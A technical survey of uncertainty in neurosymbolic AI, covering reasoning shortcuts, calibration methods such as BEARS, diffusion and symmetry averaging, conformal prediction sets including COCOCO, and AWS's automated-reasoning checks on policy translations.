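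### Why doubt costs accuracy

Let *p* be the probability that the left digit is 1, and *q* the probability that the right digit is 1. An independent model then calculates:

probability that the digits differ = *p* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Full doubt about each digit means that *p* and *q* are both 0.5. Each of the four pairs then has a probability of 0.25, so "differ" has a probability of only 0.5 and the model no longer solves the task. Partial doubt also lowers the probability of "differ". With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. It reaches 1 only when one of *p* and *q* is 1 and the other is 0. Training rewards a high probability for the right label, so it pushes the model toward full confidence in one reading of the digits.

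A model that gives each pair of digits its own probability can assign 0.5 to (0,1) and 0.5 to (1,0). Each digit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probability that they differ is still 1.

The driving task has the same problem. If an independent model gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, it gives a probability of 0.25 to neither being present, and therefore to "go", when the car should certainly stop.

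Van Krieken and colleagues trained an independent model on the XOR task 20 times from different random starting points. All 20 runs learned the label, but 11 learned the swapped digits and were highly confident in them. The average calibration error for the digits was 0.55, consistent with an error near 0 in nine runs and near 1 in the other 11. The models' confidence therefore did not show which runs had learned the wrong digits.

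### The general theorem and its exceptions

The theorem covers any number of yes-or-no concepts. It assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It places no limit on which functions of the input the independent model's network can compute, so it also holds for larger networks.

Several readings of the concepts can all keep the answers right, as the correct and swapped readings of the XOR digits do. For any true combination of concepts, each reading reports one combination, and together these form a list. According to the theorem, an independent model can give some probability to every reading at once only if, in each list, some concepts are fixed and the others take every possible combination of values.

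A model that treats concepts as independent and is uncertain about several of them gives some probability to every combination of their values. Any combination that leads to a wrong answer lowers the probability of the right one. In XOR, uncertainty about both digits spreads probability over four pairs, two of which give the wrong label.

The exceptions are cases where the doubtful concepts do not affect the answer. If a rule uses only the left digit, for example, the model can have any degree of uncertainty about the right one. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules meaningless in practice, but ordinary rules can contain partial exceptions. A car must stop at a red light whether or not there is also a pedestrian, so an independent model can be certain of the light and unsure about the pedestrian. It cannot be unsure which of the two it has detected, which is the doubt that would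 make the ambulance brake.

A stricter theorem shows that an independent model can express every possible degree of preference among the readings only if each list contains a single combination, or two that differ in exactly one concept.

In some real scenes, the image does not determine the concepts. Suppose a lorry hides a junction, but the cars ahead are braking. There may be a red light or a pedestrian, and ruling out one makes the other more likely. An independent model cannot represent this link, so it cannot match the correct probabilities even if the training data label every concept.

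### The dispute over traffic lights

The same group had argued in a 2024 paper that independence biases systems towards certainty. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) attributed this bias to the training examples instead. They used a task from the 2024 paper with a red and a green light, at most one of which may be on. Images of handwritten digits represented the lights, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the label showed only whether the pair obeyed the rule.

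The 2024 analysis covered only pairs that obey the rule. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires trained an independent model on such pairs alone, and it predicted that both lights were off for every input. When they added pairs that break the rule, the model learned to classify the lights almost perfectly.

Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task contains no shortcut for an independent model. Only pairs with both lights on break the rule, so the model can learn what a 1 looks like from those examples. It can then learn to recognise a 0 from the mixed pairs, where the other digit is a 1. In XOR, each label fits two pairs, so the label never determines either digit. A lack of rule-breaking examples cannot explain the XOR result, because the training data included both matching and differing pairs.

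Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also argue that independence does not limit what systems such as DeepProbLog can express, because they are full programming languages. A developer could add a hidden coin toss to the XOR program that decides whether to swap both digits. The digits that reach the rule would then be linked, even though the coin and the network's readings are independent. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but point out that researchers normally test these systems on fixed programs without such additions. Marra and colleagues similarly argue that independence is a modelling choice and that the limits apply only to models that make it.

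The objection therefore refutes a general claim that independence is harmful, but not the theorem. Independence did no harm on the traffic lights because the training data determined what each concept meant.

### Why the training loss matters too

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also found a problem with a more expressive model, which had a separate output for each of the four pairs of lights. The model gave most of its probability to the same permitted pair, whichever permitted pair it was shown.

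The usual loss depends only on the total probability of the combinations that lead to the right answer. In XOR, an even split between (0,1) and (1,0) gives the same loss as certainty in either, so the loss does not favor models that express doubt. Training also tends to widen any initial difference between these combinations. Each update raises a combination's score in proportion to its current probability, so the gap grows between one that starts at 0.3 and one that starts at 0.2. Zombori and colleagues proved this winner-take-all effect in 2024 for a network with one layer and observed it in deeper ones.

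Van Krieken and colleagues therefore tried a loss that is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all combinations that fit the label. They compared it with the usual loss on three models: the independent model, a model with an output for each pair, and a sequential model that predicts the left digit and then uses it to predict the right.

| Model | Loss | XOR: labels right | XOR: concept ECE | Lights: concepts right | Lights: concept ECE |
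|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Usual | 99.8% | 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Independent | Even split | 51.5% | 0.29 | 46.3% | 0.30 |
| Output per pair | Usual | 99.7% | 0.45 | 69.3% | 0.30 |
| Output per pair | Even split | 99.7% | 0.07 | 75.7% | 0.01 |
| Sequential | Usual | 99.9% | 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Sequential | Even split | 99.9% | 0.10 | 88.8% | 0.15 |

On XOR, the two expressive models solved the task and expressed suitable doubt only when trained with the even-split loss. The independent model learned almost nothing with that loss, because the loss is lowest when the model gives every digit a probability of 0.5.

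On the traffic-light task, the even-split loss encourages doubt that the data could have removed. A model that cannot tell the three permitted pairs apart, and so reports both lights as off for all of them, would get about 75% of the lights right. The model with an output per pair scored almost exactly that. The sequential model did well on both tasks but needed a different loss for each, so a developer would have to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing the loss.

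### Revealing concepts step by step

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed. Predictions within a step are independent, so fast calculation methods still work, but later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

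In the XOR task, the model might reveal the left digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it reveals a 0, the network can then predict with certainty that the right digit is 1, and if it reveals a 1, that the right digit is 0. Repeated runs on the same image would produce (0,1) and (1,0) equally often, but never (0,0) or (1,1). To answer a question, the system samples many complete combinations of concepts, applies the rules to each and returns the most common answer. Its confidence in a concept is the share of samples that contain it.

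The training data contain no concept labels, so the system samples combinations of concepts that fit, or nearly fit, the known answer. It hides some of them in each sample and trains the network to restore them. Other parts of the loss reward right answers and, as in BEARS, high entropy.

The way the system measures entropy makes a large difference. The restricted version considers only combinations that give the right answer, while the simple version considers all of them. These are the results on MNIST-Half, the digit-sum task with four training sums:

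| System | Digits right | Concept ECE, familiar sums | Concept ECE, unseen sums | Unseen sums right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.8% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 5.8% |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 43.3% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 6.3% |
| Diffusion, simple entropy | 79.4% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 10.9% |
| Diffusion, restricted entropy | 71.2% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 28.3% |

The restricted version was far better calibrated than BEARS, while the simple version was about as well calibrated as BEARS on familiar sums. But restricted entropy requires either a compact circuit for the rules or a list of every combination, which is easy for two digits and impractical for large problems.

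On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images, BEARS did slightly better on the concepts than the diffusion model. Its concept calibration error was 0.16, against 0.19 for the diffusion model, and its concept F1 score was 0.193, against 0.185. For actions, the diffusion model had an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.61 for BEARS. Van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the code that earlier work had used to calculate the BDD-OIA scores. Their corrections lowered the concept calibration error from 0.58 to 0.16 for BEARS and from 0.84 to 0.39 for DeepProbLog.

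The diffusion model's clearest advantage is on large problems. One test required finding the route with the lowest total difficulty across a map of 900 cells, each with one of five difficulty levels. The diffusion model succeeded on 97.4% of maps, compared with 93.7% for the best alternative. The test did not measure whether the model's uncertainty about the difficulty levels was appropriate.

Training took between 1 and 17 hours per run on an older graphics card, and repeating all the runs would take an estimated 600 hours. The calibration tests used 1,000 samples per input. The weight on entropy needs careful tuning, because a high value slows training and a low one can leave the model overconfident. Without a compact circuit for the rules, the method needs an answer that splits into parts, such as the cells of a route, so that training can reward partial success.

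### Averaging over symmetries

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, make a single trained network express doubt without retraining it. Their theory uses homotopy type theory, which tracks the ways two objects can be the same, but the practical method needs only ordinary symmetry.

A symmetry here is a relabelling of the concepts that can be undone and never changes the answer. XOR has two: leaving the digits alone and swapping 0 and 1 in both images. The method applies every relabelling *g* in the full set *G* to the network's probabilities and averages the results:

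p̄(c | x) = (1 ÷ |G|) × Σ p(g⁻¹c | x)

If the network gives (0,1) a probability of 0.98 and (1,0) a probability of 0.02, swapping the digits reverses these figures, and averaging the original and swapped probabilities gives each pair 0.5. The label's probability stays the same because both pairs have the same label. This resembles a BEARS ensemble, except that the system calculates the alternative readings instead of training a network to find each one.

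In the main test, a network saw single digits from 0 to 5. The digits 1 and 2 shared one label, 3, 4 and 5 shared another, and 0 had its own. The table shows how well each method was calibrated on the five ambiguous digits.

| Method | Networks | Training passes | Labels right | ECE on ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| Averaging over symmetries | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
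| Even-split loss | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| Diffusion, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.102 |

Averaging had a large advantage in this comparison because it used the researchers' knowledge of which digits were interchangeable. The even-split loss used equivalent information, but BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn uncertainty through training. The result shows how useful the symmetries are when they are already known.

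A variant of XOR based on whether digits are odd or even shows why calibration alone is not enough to judge a model. Averaging had a calibration error of 0.013 and kept label accuracy at 97%. An independent model with the even-split loss had a similar calibration error of 0.016, but its label accuracy was 50%. It had learned nothing, and its constant uncertainty happened to be well calibrated.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also tested the method with the wrong symmetries. When they included only the swap of 1 and 2, the network became well calibrated on those digits but remained overconfident about 3, 4 and 5. When they wrongly treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, label accuracy fell to 83.5%, but the calibration error on the ambiguous digits was 0.009, lower than with the correct symmetries. Developers can therefore detect this mistake by checking label accuracy, but not by checking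 calibration.

Averaging takes little computation when there are few symmetries, as in the digit test, which had 12. But the number of symmetries can grow very quickly with more concepts, and the experiments used only handwritten digits. The method may also miss shortcuts that do not come from a symmetry. For example, averaging over relabellings of single digits would change nothing on MNIST-Half, because none of its shortcuts is one-to-one.

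### Using outside knowledge to choose a reading

A developer sometimes knows more about the concepts than the task's rules specify. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) adds such knowledge to training as an ontology, a set of statements about how concepts relate. The network still treats concepts as independent, so it cannot express doubt about readings that depend on each other. The ontology instead steers training toward some readings over others.

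For example, the statement might be that a light is not both red and green. If the network gives each colour a probability of 0.5, each of the four combinations starts at 0.25. The method multiplies the probability of any combination that breaks the statement by e^(−βλ), where λ is the statement's weight and β sets the strength of all the statements together. When β and λ are both 1, this factor is about 0.37. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, "red and green" falls from 0.25 to about 0.11. The statement is soft because this combination remains possible. If the statement were a hard rule and were wrong, it could exclude the true combination altogether.

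The statements help only if they settle something the labels leave open. In a test on digit sums, Song and Hoehndorf always put the smaller digit on the left, an order the sum does not reveal, and added statements that favoured it. The F1 score for the digits was 0.50, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative without concept labels. Removing only the ordering statements lowered the score to 0.26.

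The gain was smaller on a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, where F1 was 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the next-best methods. Concept calibration error did not improve. It was 0.35, about the same as DeepProbLog's, while a BEARS ensemble of three networks had an error of 0.18. The method would therefore be of little help to a developer who needs to know which concepts are doubtful.

The method needs only one network, and the extra calculation was small in these tests, which had at most 100 combinations, but the circuits can grow exponentially when many concepts share statements. Finding reliable statements may be harder. For the driving data, Song and Hoehndorf accepted a statement only if fewer than 5% of the real concept labels broke it. This check requires the labels that these systems are meant to do without. Wrong statements can also do harm. When Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added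 one that favoured a shortcut, the system moved towards that shortcut as they increased the statement's weight. Randomly deleting statements, by contrast, made the results worse gradually.

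## Sets of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate

BEARS, diffusion models and averaging over symmetries can improve a system's calibration, but they don't guarantee how often the system will be wrong. Conformal prediction offers such a guarantee without changing the trained system. It replaces the system's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

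### A score, a threshold and a set

The method needs a score for how odd a candidate answer looks for a given input. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.6 has a score of 0.4. It also needs a calibration set, which consists of examples with known answers that the model has not trained on. The scores of the true answers in these *n* examples indicate how odd a true answer usually looks. For a chosen error rate α, the threshold is:

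q = the ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new input *x* contains every answer *y* that scores no higher than the threshold:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and the user accepts an error rate of 10%. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A model shown two handwritten digits might assign probabilities of 0.60 to a sum of 12, 0.25 to 13, 0.10 to 11 and 0.05 to 10. The answer set is then {12, 13}.

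If the new example comes from the same source as the 19 others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 20, ignoring ties. The set contains the true answer if that rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. The formal condition for this guarantee is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely.

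This argument does not depend on how good the model is, so the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. A poor model still achieves the chosen coverage, but with larger sets. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) gives the extreme case of a random score, where a set with 90% coverage contains, on average, 90% of all possible answers.

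### Why one level is not enough

A neurosymbolic system reports both concepts and an answer, and a user may need to rely on either. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, present COCOCO, a method that adds a set for each to an already trained system. They set three requirements:

- Consistency: the concepts and answers in the two sets must fit together under the rules.
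- Coverage: both sets must have a guaranteed probability of containing the truth.
- Conciseness: both sets should be as small as possible.

Suppose the answer set for the two digits is {12, 13}, and a separate calibration of the concepts gives {(4,7), (5,7)}.

A method that builds only the answer set gives a single guess for the concepts, with no guarantee. A guess of (5,7) also doesn't account for the 13 in the answer set. In a COCOCO experiment on chest X-rays, the single guess was right for only 47% of images. The system could instead use abduction to list every pair of digits that adds up to 12 or 13. That list has the same coverage as the answer set but contains 13 pairs, most of which look nothing like the image.

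Building only the concept set gives no guarantee for a single answer. Deducing a set of answers from the concept set makes the answer set larger, because every combination of concepts, however unlikely, can add an answer. On the chest X-rays, the deduced sets contained 3.19 of the five possible answers on average, compared with 1.63 for sets calibrated directly on the answers.

An earlier method by Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) builds both sets but revises only the set of answers. In the example, it would leave 12 as the only answer but keep the pair (4,7), even though that pair adds up to 11.

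### One revision

COCOCO revises both sets at once:

revised answers = answers in the answer set that follow from some combination in the concept set

revised concepts = combinations in the concept set that lead to some answer in the answer set

The pairs (4,7) and (5,7) add up to 11 and 12, and the candidate answers are 12 and 13. Neither pair adds up to 13, so that answer is removed. The pair (4,7) is also removed because 11 is not in the answer set. This leaves the pair (5,7) and the answer 12.

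A second pass would change nothing. Any pair that survives the first pass has its sum in the answer set, and that sum also survives because the pair produces it. Likewise, any sum that survives has a pair that produces it, and that pair also survives. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one pass is always enough and that it removes only what must be removed to make the two sets consistent.

Building the initial concept set is harder than revising it. Few data sets label every concept in every example, so COCOCO calibrates each concept separately and then takes all combinations of the remaining values. The concepts' error rates can add up. To keep the total at 5% for two digits, the method allows each digit an error rate of 2.5%. With 21 concepts, as in the BDD-OIA driving data, each would get about 0.24%. The threshold formula then needs at least 419 calibration examples to exclude any value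 of any concept.

### How much of the guarantee survives

Suppose the answer set and the concept set each have an error rate of 5%. If the rules are correct, the revised concept set can miss the true digits for only two reasons. The original concept set may have missed them, which happens in at most 5% of cases. Or the answer set may have missed the true sum, in which case the revision removes the true digits, and this also happens in at most 5% of cases. Even if the two failures never coincide, they affect at most 10% of cases, so coverage is at least 90%. The argument for the revised answer set is the same. With α as the error rate for answers and β as the rate for concepts:

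coverage after revision ≥ 1 − α − β + probability that both failures occur together

A user who wants 90% coverage after revision should therefore choose 5% for each set, not 10%.

The guarantee weakens if the true concepts do not always lead to the true answer. Let δ be the probability that the true answer follows from the concept set when that set contains the true concepts. Leaving out the small term for joint failures, the bound for answers becomes:

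coverage of revised answers ≥ (1 − β) × δ − α

If both error rates are 5% and δ is 0.8, this is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.71. A similar formula for the concepts uses the probability that abduction recovers the true ones.

For example, suppose a tree blocks the road and the driving rule omits fallen trees. The answer set is {go, stop}, and the concept set correctly contains only "no red light, no pedestrian". The rule derives "go" from these concepts, so the revision deletes "stop". The car is left with one answer, which is wrong and looks more certain than before. The original answer set is safer when the rules are doubtful, because it is calibrated on the true answers, including those the rules get wrong. Developers can estimate δ beforehand by counting how often the rules derive the true answer from the true concepts in labelled data.

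### Results on eight data sets

Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO on DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. They used 20% of each test set for calibration and the rest for evaluation. They aimed for 90% coverage in each set of possible answers before revision, which guarantees only 80% coverage afterwards.

Four of the tasks use handwritten digits. In one, the answer is whether a sum is odd or even, and in the other three it is the sum itself. In the chest X-ray task, the answer is a severity level equal to how many of four findings are present, a rule made up for the experiment. In the restaurant task, the answer is the most common of five ratings drawn from a review. CIFAR-10 and RIVAL-10 contain photographs of animals and vehicles, described by seven attributes such as "wings" and "metallic".

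The table gives the average set size for DeepProbLog, with measured coverage in brackets. The system trained without concept labels on the digits and with them on the other tasks.

| Task | Possible combinations of concepts | Concept set, revising answers only | Concept set, COCOCO | Answer set, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, all pairs | 100 | 1.00 (0.90) | 0.99 (0.90) | 0.90 (0.90) |
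| MNIST-Half | 25 | 25.00 (1.00) | 2.20 (0.89) | 0.89 (0.89) |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 100 | 100.00 (1.00) | 12.13 (0.90) | 1.55 (0.90) |
| Odd or even sum | 100 | 46.81 (0.93) | 27.92 (0.84) | 0.90 (0.90) |
| Chest X-rays | 16 | 5.30 (0.91) | 2.90 (0.83) | 1.60 (0.88) |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.06 (0.90) | 53.49 (0.83) | 2.31 (0.87) |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 20.75 (0.93) | 18.87 (0.88) | 1.76 (0.90) |
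| RIVAL-10 | 128 | 6.33 (0.92) | 5.85 (0.84) | 1.20 (0.89) |

COCOCO's concept sets were smaller than those of Ramalingam and colleagues on every task, but their coverage was 5 to 11 percentage points lower on all tasks except the digit sums with all pairs. The second revision causes this loss of coverage. The lowest coverage was 83%, which is below the 90% target but above the guaranteed 80%.

The largest reductions in set size came on MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd, where reasoning shortcuts make the system overconfident about wrong digits. Calibration corrected for this by enlarging the concept sets until they contained every possible pair of digits. The revision then kept all the pairs with a permitted sum, as abduction from the answers alone would have done. COCOCO's small sets on these tasks therefore come from arithmetic rather than from what the network recognised in the images.

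The gain also depends on the answer set excluding some answers. With Logic Tensor Networks, the original answer set for every chest X-ray contained all five severity levels, so it could not rule out any concepts. The average concept set shrank only from 6.58 combinations to 6.56.

On average, COCOCO took about 1.2 times as long as the original system when that system was trained with concept labels, and 1.6 times as long when it was not. Listing combinations becomes impractical with many concepts, as in BDD-OIA, but all eight tasks are much smaller than that.

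### Were the rules ever wrong?

Bortolotti and colleagues describe COCOCO as robust to imperfect knowledge, but their tests cover only incomplete rules. In CIFAR-10 and RIVAL-10, the seven attributes cannot distinguish a dog from a horse or a car from a truck, so the true attributes uniquely identify only six of the ten classes. If the system picks one class from each tied pair, the true attributes give the right answer in about 80% of cases. With error rates of 10%, the bound on answer coverage is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62.

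The measured coverage of the revised answers was much higher, at 0.89 to 0.90. This is hard to reconcile with the coverage of only 0.74 to 0.78 for answers deduced from the concept set alone, because the revised set is part of the deduced set and cannot contain the true answer more often. The two calculations probably treat ties differently. If the revision keeps both "dog" and "horse" when the rules allow either, the incomplete rules never remove the true answer, and the high coverage is little evidence of what happens when rules do remove it. A stricter test would use rules that lead to a definite wrong answer, as the driving rule does with a fallen tree.

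### Choosing the size first

In ordinary conformal prediction, the user chooses the error rate and has to accept whatever set sizes result. A doctor might instead prefer to see at most five possibilities and know how reliable they are. Raising the error rate until the sets are small enough would undermine the usual guarantee, which assumes that the user fixed the rate before seeing the data.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) solves this with e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 for true answers. Such a number can reach 10 in at most 10% of cases, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. A set of all candidates with an e-value under 10 therefore has at least 90% coverage. COCOCO calculates the e-value of a candidate by comparing its score with the average score:

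E = (n + 1) × candidate's score ÷ (sum of calibration scores + candidate's score)

Suppose 19 calibration scores add up to 10. A candidate with a score of 2 has an e-value of 20 × 2 ÷ 12, or 3.3, so it stays in the set. A candidate needs a score of 10 to reach an e-value of 10 and be excluded. COCOCO's score is the negative logarithm of the probability, so this excludes only candidates with a probability of about 0.00005 or less. E-values are cautious in this way and generally gave larger sets than the standard method at the same error rate.

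In return, the guarantee still holds approximately when the user chooses the error rate after seeing the data, but it then applies to the average of the rates chosen. E-values also remove the need to divide the error rate among the concepts, because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value. Averaging is less useful when only one concept looks odd. With four concepts, if the other three have e-values near zero, the odd one needs a value of 40 to bring the average to 10.

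Bortolotti and colleagues tried budgets of two answers and five combinations of concepts on the chest X-rays. The sets contained 1.80 answers and 3.57 combinations on average, with coverage of 0.91 and 0.89. The budget limits the average size over all patients, so a doctor could still see more than five combinations for one patient. The average error rates were 18% for answers and 23% for concepts, which together guarantee only about 59% coverage after revision, much less than the measured coverage.

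### Conformal sets inside programs

The method of Ledaguenel and colleagues works only on the answers. For a task with several yes-or-no labels, it builds a conformal set of label combinations and deletes those that break the rules. This loses no coverage if every true answer in the test data obeys the rules. The method would suit a task with reliable rules and no need to explain the answer through concepts.

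Other researchers pass sets through whole programs. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies tools that write a program from a few examples of inputs and desired outputs. If a network misreads an example image, the tool may reject the right program. The paper's tool, SmartLabel, replaces each network's output with a conformal set and keeps any program that could produce the desired output under some reading in the set. This also keeps wrong programs, so SmartLabel asks the user questions until all remaining programs behave identically. It found the right program on 98% of the test problems, with fewer than five rounds of questions on average, while earlier techniques did so on at most 65%.

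*Quasar* (2025) uses such sets in code written by language models. When a program queries another model about whether a picture contains alcohol, the reply can be the set {yes, no}, and the program continues running with both values. A single threshold adjustment, calibrated on separate data, controls the error rate.

Both systems start from uncertain perception and reason forward, for example by deducing answers from a set of concepts. SmartLabel comes closest to metacognitive control because it uses the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask. COCOCO returns its two sets and leaves the next step to the user.

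### An average over cases

*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) states that the coverage guarantee holds on average over all inputs and not for any specific one, so 90% coverage does not give each set a 90% chance of being right. If 10% of driving images show fog and the rest show clear weather, a system could reach 90% coverage overall with 95% in clear weather and only 45% in fog. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each input if the data may follow any continuous distribution.

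The average is also over possible calibration sets, as *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) states explicitly. A developer has only one such set, which may be unrepresentative. With 19 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the system's long-run coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. More calibration examples reduce this risk.

New inputs must also resemble the calibration data, so a car calibrated in summer has no guarantee in snow. The same problem arises when a system selects its inputs, for example by applying conformal prediction only to cases that an error detector has flagged. Those cases are harder than average, so the developer would need to calibrate on flagged cases as well.

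COCOCO also needs concept labels for calibration, even if the system was trained without them. For the chest X-rays, calibration used about 175 images with four labels each. Full training would require far more, but a developer with no concept labels cannot build the concept set. The method also needs the labels to detect shortcuts, because calibration compares the network's concepts with the intended ones.

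### Reading an empty or very large set

On the digit sums with all pairs, the average answer set contained 0.90 answers, so at least a tenth of the sets were empty. DeepProbLog gave the right sum 98% of the time on this task. Calibration brought coverage down to the requested 90% by choosing a threshold so strict that even the system's best answer often failed it. Nearly all the non-empty sets contained the right sum, so the best answer was also right in roughly four out of five cases where the set was empty. An empty set here marks an unusual input but is weak evidence of an error. The user could request a lower error rate or always include the best answer, which can only raise coverage.

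COCOCO can also produce empty sets when the concept set and the answer set disagree. For example, if the concept set is {(4,7)} and the answer set is {13}, the revision removes everything. If the rules are correct, at least one of the original sets must have missed the truth, so an empty set of this kind is a much stronger warning. An interface should also show the original sets, because the revised ones look the same in both situations.

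A very large set indicates that the scores cannot distinguish the correct answer from the alternatives. When a concept set contains all 100 pairs of digits, the network's readings are useless as evidence about individual digits, even if its sums are usually right. Here too the original set is more revealing, because the revision cuts the 100 pairs to about 12 and makes the readings look more informative than they are.

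If a system abstains unless the set contains exactly one candidate, the coverage guarantee does not carry over to the answers it gives. Suppose that in 50 of 100 cases the set contains every possible answer, and in the other 50 it contains just one, which is right 40 times. Coverage is 90%, because the large sets always contain the right answer, but one in five of the answers the system gives is wrong.

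## Amazon's checks on statements translated into logic

Most of the systems described so far extract concepts from images, but in others a language model translates text into logic for a solver. Such translation suits company rules such as leave policies and refund terms, which people write in ordinary language but have the if-then structure that solvers need.

### A valid proof about the wrong rule

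Suppose a handbook says that employees can take parental leave after one year of service. A correct translation would be:

if months of service > 12, then eligible for parental leave

A language model that misreads "after one year" as "within one year" would write this instead:

if months of service ≤ 12, then eligible for parental leave

A chatbot tells an employee who started three months ago that she is eligible for leave. Given the second rule, a solver will produce a valid proof that this answer is correct. This is a translation error, a mistake in turning natural language into formal logic that leaves the later reasoning valid but about the wrong claim. The solver cannot detect the error because it receives only the formula, not the handbook. Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence.

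Some translation mistakes are easy to catch. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found errors in about a quarter of the solver programs that Claude wrote, but most were mismatched data types, which a solver rejects. The dangerous errors produce a formula that still runs, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists several, including a reversed "if" and "then", a missing "not", and "some" in place of "all". Models in the legal study also added assumptions that the text did not support, and their errors fell into a few recurring patterns.

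Kong and colleagues, who proposed the verification gate, argue that its guarantee still holds when a language model writes the formulas, as long as a sound program checks the result. This is true of the formulas, but their example is a system that solved 95% of the problems in miniF2F, a mathematics collection whose problems are already stated in formal logic. A handbook must first be translated into formal logic.

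### From a document to rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service that uses this arrangement to check chatbot answers against a company's policies. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The software first splits the policy document into passages. A language model then turns each passage into variables and rules. For a parental leave policy, the variables might be whether someone works full-time, how many months they have worked and whether they are eligible. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

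Each variable has a plain-language description that helps the translating models match a user's words to the variable. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. For example, if the description of "months of service" does not explain how to handle years, a model may fail to turn "2 years" into 24 months.

People can then review the rules, although this step is optional. The software warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, and displays the rules in English using fixed templates instead of a language model, which could misdescribe them. Reviewers can write test questions with known answers, or have the solver generate situations that the rules allow. For the misread leave rule, the solver might generate an eligible employee with three months of service, which anyone who knew the policy would reject.

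### Three translations and a verdict

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If a full-time employee who has worked for 18 months asks whether she can take leave and the chatbot says yes, the premises are that she is full-time and has worked for 18 months, and the conclusion is that she is eligible.

A solver then compares what the translations mean, so differences in wording do not matter. For each claim of the form "if P, then C", it calculates:

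confidence = number of translations that imply "if P, then C" ÷ number of translations

A translation that rules out P does not count, because it would imply the claim trivially. AWS describes the check as a test of equivalence, but it tests implication in only one direction. Suppose two models include both premises and the third leaves out "full-time". The third model's claim is stronger, since it makes anyone with 18 months of service eligible. It implies the other two models' claim, which therefore gets a confidence of 3/3. Their claim does not imply the stronger one, which gets only 1/3.

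By default, ARc requires a confidence of 3/3 before it gives a verdict on a claim. These are the possible outputs:

| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and premises |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
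| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the system's limits |

The solver looks for impossible premises before it looks for valid conclusions. A contradiction implies every conclusion, so any answer would otherwise pass.

"Translation ambiguous" is a form of abstention. The output includes two competing translations and a situation in which they differ. A developer can use these to improve the variable descriptions or to ask the user what they meant.

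An and colleagues illustrate "satisfiable" with a park's admission fees. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The price with the usual senior discount is $35.75. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, which lowers the total to $35.34 even though using credits reduces the discount. The solver found this option, while two Claude models working without one accepted the chatbot's answer.

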